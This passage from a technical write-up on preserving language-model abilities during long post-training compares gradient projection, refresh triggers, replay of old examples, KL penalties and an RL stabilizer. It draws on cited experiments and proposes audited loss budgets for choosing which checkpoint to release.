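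| Accumulate | Everything covered by past estimates, including outdated ones | Grows with each addition | There are a few distinct abilities, their directions are stable, and the old data will not be available later |

When the reference loss is fixed, the natural choice is to replace older gradients with the current one. Only the current gradient determines an update's first-order effect on that loss, so keeping older gradients in the basis restricts the update further without adding first-order protection. Older gradients can still help reduce noise, but averaging them does this without enlarging the basis.

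Chavan and colleagues' results support keeping the original leading directions of the weights when retaining old abilities matters most. Refreshing the directions often makes sense if the developer will accept losing some old ability for better performance on the new task.

A developer who adds abilities during post-training can accumulate reference data instead of directions. After safety training, for example, the developer could add a set of refusals to the existing reference sets before starting RL, then recompute every gradient at the current weights. The number of protected directions would then grow with the number of abilities, however often the developer refreshes them. The developer could also record the loss on each set when adding it, as a fixed value to check later models against.

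## Keeping capabilities over thousands of steps

A developer who plans 5,000 steps of post-training has little direct evidence for how well constraints will hold. Sun and colleagues refreshed their constraints in runs of about 300 steps, counting SFT and DPO together. The longest runs by Ma and colleagues took 512 to 569 steps, and none of those used projection without replay. A few RL runs have lasted 2,000 steps with a related kind of projection, but the published scores cover only the trained task. A developer therefore needs a way to detect failing constraints during the run and a method other than projection to recover lost capabilities.

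### When to refresh

Re-estimating the directions every K steps is the simplest rule and the only one with published tests on reference gradients in language-model post-training. Over 5,000 steps, Sun and colleagues' intervals would require 1,000 refreshes at the DPO setting or 167 at the SFT setting. A fixed interval limits the age of the directions but does not adjust for how fast they turn. If the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, most refreshes become unnecessary. If a new training stage raises the learning rate, the directions may become outdated long before the next refresh.

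A distance trigger adapts to such changes:

1. At each refresh, save a copy of the weights.
2. Every few steps, measure the length of the difference between the current weights and the copy.
3. Refresh when that length passes a threshold.

A distance trigger refreshes the reference gradient once the weights have moved a set distance since the last refresh. This follows the refresh-length bound, in which harm grows with the distance traveled between refreshes. A short pilot run can supply the threshold. If refreshing every 5 steps works well in the pilot, the developer records how far the weights move in those 5 steps. When the weights later move a tenth as fast in a steady direction, the next refresh comes after 50 steps. But the trigger ignores the direction of movement, so it can miss a short move that turns the reference gradient sharply and can cause a refresh after a long move that hardly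 turns it. With LoRA, the developer should measure the change in the product of the two small matrices, not in each matrix separately. Ikram and colleagues used a distance trigger on a small image network, but nobody appears to have tested one in language-model post-training.

Measuring the angle detects rotation directly. The developer computes a reference gradient on new examples at the current weights, compares it with the stored one, and corrects the angle for the noise floor. This takes as much computation as a refresh, so it is more useful for choosing the next interval than for deciding whether to refresh. For example, the developer could double the interval if the corrected angle is below 10 degrees and halve it if the angle is above 20 degrees. A projected step can do at most 17 percent of the worst unprotected first-order harm at 10 degrees, and at most 34 percent at 20 degrees.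 *Q-GaLore* lengthens its intervals in a similar way, but for an optimizer's subspace during pretraining. Angle measurement seems to have no published test on protected directions in post-training. It also doesn't detect unrepresentative reference data, and it can lead to unnecessary refreshes when the reference gradient is so short that its direction hardly matters.

The last option is to watch the reference loss on examples held out from the constraint. This needs only forward passes and can detect harm from any cause, including curvature and Adam's rescaling, but only after the harm has occurred. It also doesn't identify the cause, which matters because a refresh won't help if Adam is undoing the projection. An average loss can stay flat while individual answers change, as it did in one of Ma and colleagues' Mistral settings. They recorded the loss on separate old examples every 16 steps,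 but used it to study the runs rather than to trigger refreshes.

These rules work best together. Distance can determine when to refresh, with a maximum number of steps between refreshes. The held-out loss, compared with its value before training, can determine whether to continue the run.

### Time and memory

Projection lengthened Sun and colleagues' SFT run by 61 percent, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety data instead lengthened it by 125 percent, to 4 hours 5 minutes. At the same speeds, 5,000 steps would take about 39 hours without protection and 63 hours with projection.

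This comparison makes replay look slower than it has to be. General examples made up half of the mixed data and 84 percent of its tokens. If the extra time is proportional to the number of general examples, a mix with one general example in ten would have added about 15 minutes, much less than projection did.

Fixed activation constraints take less time than either. With Niu and colleagues' method, an RL step on Llama3-8B took 84.8 seconds, compared with 81.2 seconds without protection. Peak GPU memory rose from 68.7 to 72.1 GB. They computed the projection once, so these figures don't include refreshes. Each refresh would require another pass over the reference data and a new decomposition for every layer.

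Memory is the main limit on methods that protect full gradients. Each direction takes 14 GB in a 7-billion-parameter model, so Sun and colleagues' two directions would take 28 GB, which a developer can spread across several GPUs, but 100 directions would take 1.4 TB. The distance trigger adds 14 GB for the saved weights, and a running average for each of two reference gradients adds 28 GB.

LoRA greatly reduces these requirements because the gradient covers only the small added matrices. A rank-16 LoRA on all the linear layers of Mistral-7B has about 42 million trainable parameters, so one direction takes 84 MB and 100 take 8.4 GB.

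### Replaying old examples

Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, needs no protected directions. Each step follows the new-task gradient plus λ times the old-task gradient.

The effect depends on λ. Take the earlier two-weight example, with a new-task gradient of (1, −7) and an old-task gradient of (3, 4). For a small step of plain gradient descent, the two losses fall at these rates:

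| Replay weight λ | Combined gradient | Fall in new loss | Fall in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −7) | 50 | −25 (a rise) |
| 1 | (4, −3) | 25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | (5.5, −1) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | (7, 1) | 0 | 25 |

At λ = 1, replay gives exactly the same step as projection. With a larger λ, replay also reduces the old loss but makes less progress on the new task. Ma and colleagues prove that the old loss still falls when the loss surface is curved, if the step is short enough.

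Replay pulls the model back toward the old minimum because it computes the gradient of the old loss at the current weights. If that loss is bowl-shaped, the gradient grows as the model moves away from the minimum, so the pull gets stronger. Replay still depends on representative data, because a large enough error in the gradient estimated from the sample can cancel the benefit.

Ma and colleagues tested replay on Mistral with about one old example for every nine new ones. In the sentiment-code task, the model kept 97.83 percent of its answers on the original questions and 73.96 percent on the stricter ones. Its accuracy on the new task was 93.80 percent, slightly higher than the unprotected model's 92.40 percent. Their best projection method kept about as many old answers but reached only 89.01 percent on the new task.

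Replay was less successful with a different new task. The next table shows the percentage of old questions that Mistral answered correctly after training.

| New task | Original questions: no replay | Original questions: replay | Stricter questions: no replay | Stricter questions: replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment as code letters | 5.43 | 97.83 | 3.65 | 73.96 |
| Sentiment in ordinary words | 47.83 | 100.00 | 99.38 | 90.42 |
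| Extracting structured data | 72.83 | 94.57 | 97.92 | 75.21 |

In the last two tasks, replay improved results on the original questions but worsened them on the stricter ones. Some of that loss was in the form of the answers rather than their content. On one set of 60 stricter questions, after training on data extraction with replay, 99.58 percent of the answers had the right content but only 82.08 percent matched the required text exactly. These two tasks had only four seeds each, but they suggest that a model can learn the style of replayed examples along with their content.

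The amount of replay mattered less than whether there was any. In a separate set of Mistral runs, replay preserved 84.24 percent of the original answers when old examples made up 2 percent of the total, 97.28 percent when they made up 5 percent, and 98.91 percent when they made up 20 percent. The timing of replay hardly changed the final score, but it did change the loss on old examples during training. When all the replay came in the second half, the model finished with 97.83 percent of its answers, but on average its loss on old examples had at some point risen by 1.0 per token. When replay was spread evenly, the loss was not above its starting value at any check. A long run should therefore spread replay evenly, so that any checkpoint is usable.

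Replay also remained effective in the longest runs. After 569 steps, Mistral with replay kept 97.28 percent of its old answers, while the unprotected model kept 2.72 percent after 512 steps on the same new data.

Ma and colleagues tested whether Mistral kept abilities learned during post-training by training it to classify news, then classify sentiment, then extract data. Without protection, accuracy on news fell from 82.03 percent just after the model learned the task to 55.47 percent at the end. With replay, it fell only to 81.25 percent. With OPLoRA, a method that protects the leading singular directions of the starting weights, it fell from 85.94 to 74.22 percent, even though almost none of the weight change lay in the protected directions. The experiment used only two seeds and 32 steps per task, but the result is plausible because protecting directions from the starting weights does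 not necessarily protect a skill the model learns later.

Sun and colleagues found replay much less attractive for safety training. Mixing in general data left both Qwen and Llama much less safe than projection did, with Qwen scoring 73.16 on StrongReject after SFT and DPO. Replay also didn't reliably preserve ability. After SFT alone, Qwen with replay scored 53.42 on instruction following and 23.57 on science questions, below the unprotected model's 57.30 and 34.18.

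Ma and colleagues replayed a small share of old examples with short, correct answers to the kinds of questions they later tested. Sun and colleagues instead replayed a large share of general conversations, which could dilute the safety training and pull the model toward answers it would not have written itself. The result from Sun and colleagues is good evidence against a half-and-half mix, but it doesn't show how a smaller, better-matched set would perform in safety training.

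### Penalties for moving away from the original model

Many RL methods use a KL penalty to keep a model's predictions close to those of the original model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two models give every next word the same probability.

Niu and colleagues compared GRPO with a KL penalty, GRPO without one, and their own projection. GRPO without the penalty made the model much safer, but the model lost considerable general ability. Adding the penalty preserved general ability but severely weakened the safety gains. Projection did well on both safety and general ability. The penalty also raised the time for each Llama step from 81.2 to 108.5 seconds. They tested the penalty at only one strength, so a weaker one might have given a better balance.

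The penalty may have worked poorly largely because of the data it was applied to. In GRPO, it compares the two models on responses to the training prompts, which in safety training are harmful requests, where the developer wants the model to change. A developer can instead apply the penalty to a separate reference set, where the model should stay the same.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, tested that version on the reverse problem of preserving aligned behavior while teaching a model something else. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to stop the harmful behavior from spreading to other topics. Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced alignment on other topics. Giving them more weight improved alignment but interfered with the new task. DPO and a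 KL penalty on the same examples gave the two best trade-offs.

In their other experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to calculate greatest common divisors from data in which the user was never wrong. It became better at math but also more likely to agree with false claims. Here gradient projection gave the best trade-off, although results varied widely across six seeds. Protection also depended on how closely the reference data matched the test, as only reference examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with false claims about them.

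Ma and colleagues got better results from replay than from a KL penalty. Mistral kept 96.74 percent of its old answers with replay, 79.35 percent with a penalty on old examples, and only 11.41 percent with a penalty on general web text. One reason may be that the penalty has no effect until the model's predictions have changed, while replay can keep making the correct answers more likely. In their replay runs, the loss on old examples fell well below its starting value, so replay was training the old skills further. This may make replay look better on questions similar to the replayed ones.

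The strength of the penalty can also be hard to choose. Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models*, varied it while training an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition math. A slightly weaker penalty made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, and a slightly stronger one eliminated the gains in math. In the middle and deeper feed-forward layers, the reward and penalty gradients conflicted throughout training.

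Qiang and colleagues also argue against removing the whole conflicting part of a gradient, because both gradients are noisy estimates and a full projection may discard useful learning. They instead vary how much they remove based on how noisy the estimates are. The same reasoning applies to reference gradients from small batches, where part of what a projection removes is noise.

### A stabilizer that ran for 2,000 steps

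Cai and colleagues, in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, turned their measure of principal-subspace intrusion into a method for preventing collapse in long RL runs. The method, Alpha-Stabler, works as follows:

1. For the first 50 updates, train normally. Run the original model on the text that the model in training writes, and find the leading tenth of its activation directions at three depths in the network. Keep these directions fixed from then on.
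2. Use the intrusion measured during those updates to set a warning threshold and a lower release threshold for each monitored layer.
3. Every three updates, measure intrusion again and smooth it over time.
4. If it stays above the warning threshold for three checks in a row, start removing the part of the layer's activation gradient that lies in the fixed directions. Stop when intrusion falls below the release threshold.

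The method kept training stable for 2,000 steps. Ordinary training eventually collapsed at every learning rate tested, while runs using the method reached similar final scores at all of them. Projecting only when triggered worked as well as projecting all the time, but starting late worked less well. The choice of directions mattered, since removing random directions or weaker activation directions helped little.

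Cai and colleagues report only the score on the trained task and the amount of intrusion, so their results would not show whether the model lost other abilities, such as factual recall, while improving at math. The protected directions also come from text written for the RL task, not from reference data for other abilities. The method changes gradients only as they pass backward through the monitored layers, so the top quarter of the network still receives ordinary gradients. The experiments covered tasks with automatically checkable answers, not safety training.

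The trigger is still a useful model for a capability constraint. A developer could set thresholds for the held-out reference loss from its normal variation early in training, and act only after several bad checks in a row. This would reduce false alarms without requiring the developer to guess a threshold in advance.

### What a developer can promise

Sun and colleagues write that their first-order result "should not be read as a global guarantee". Over thousands of steps, a more useful promise is a limit on measured loss. The developer names the reference data, states how much the loss on it may rise, and releases only a checkpoint that stays within the limit. Here is one way to do this:

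1. For each ability, prepare three separate sets of examples: one to compute reference gradients, one to monitor the run, and one for a final audit. Record the original model's loss and answers on the last two.
2. Set a budget for each ability, covering both loss and correct answers.
3. Check the monitoring set at regular intervals. Save the weights and the optimizer's memory whenever every ability is within budget.
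4. If an ability has used half its budget, refresh the directions and add replay for that ability.
5. If an ability exceeds its budget, return to the last good checkpoint and continue with more replay, a shorter refresh interval or a lower learning rate.
6. Run the final audit once, on the checkpoint chosen for release.

A checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 70 GB, with 14 GB for the weights at two bytes each and 56 GB for Adam's averages at standard precision.

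The budget has to allow for sampling error. If the audit set has 1,000 examples and the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.3 across examples, the average change has a standard error of about 0.01. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rise is below 0.03, the developer would need to measure a rise of no more than about 0.014. The audit set must be separate because a developer who checks 100 times during a run has many chances to pick a checkpoint that only looks good on the monitoring set.

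Ma and colleagues used budgets of this kind to judge their runs. They allowed the loss to rise by up to 0.20 per token and token accuracy to fall by up to 5 points, and they also set limits for complete answers and for the model's confidence in the correct token. The limits applied to all old examples together and to each type separately. All 24 of their longest replay runs passed at the end, but 11 checks during the Mistral runs had found violations, so a pass at the end does not mean every earlier checkpoint was safe to release. In their later study of the sentiment-code task, only one of eight replay runs met all the requirements, even though the average on the original questions was 97.83 percent.

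A loss budget doesn't guarantee that particular answers stay the same. Ma and colleagues prove that a stricter condition does guarantee this for a model that always picks its highest-scoring token. If the correct token leads by some margin at every point in an answer, and no token's score changes by as much as half that margin, the answer stays the same. A developer who cares about specific answers can check them by generating them again at each checkpoint.

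The promise also covers only the abilities the developer has named. In Ma and colleagues' longest runs, unprotected Qwen still answered every old test question correctly, but nearly all of those questions were arithmetic. Six of the eight runs had exceeded the confidence budget for formatting, which the questions did not cover. A developer who had named only arithmetic could have truthfully reported that no answers had been lost.
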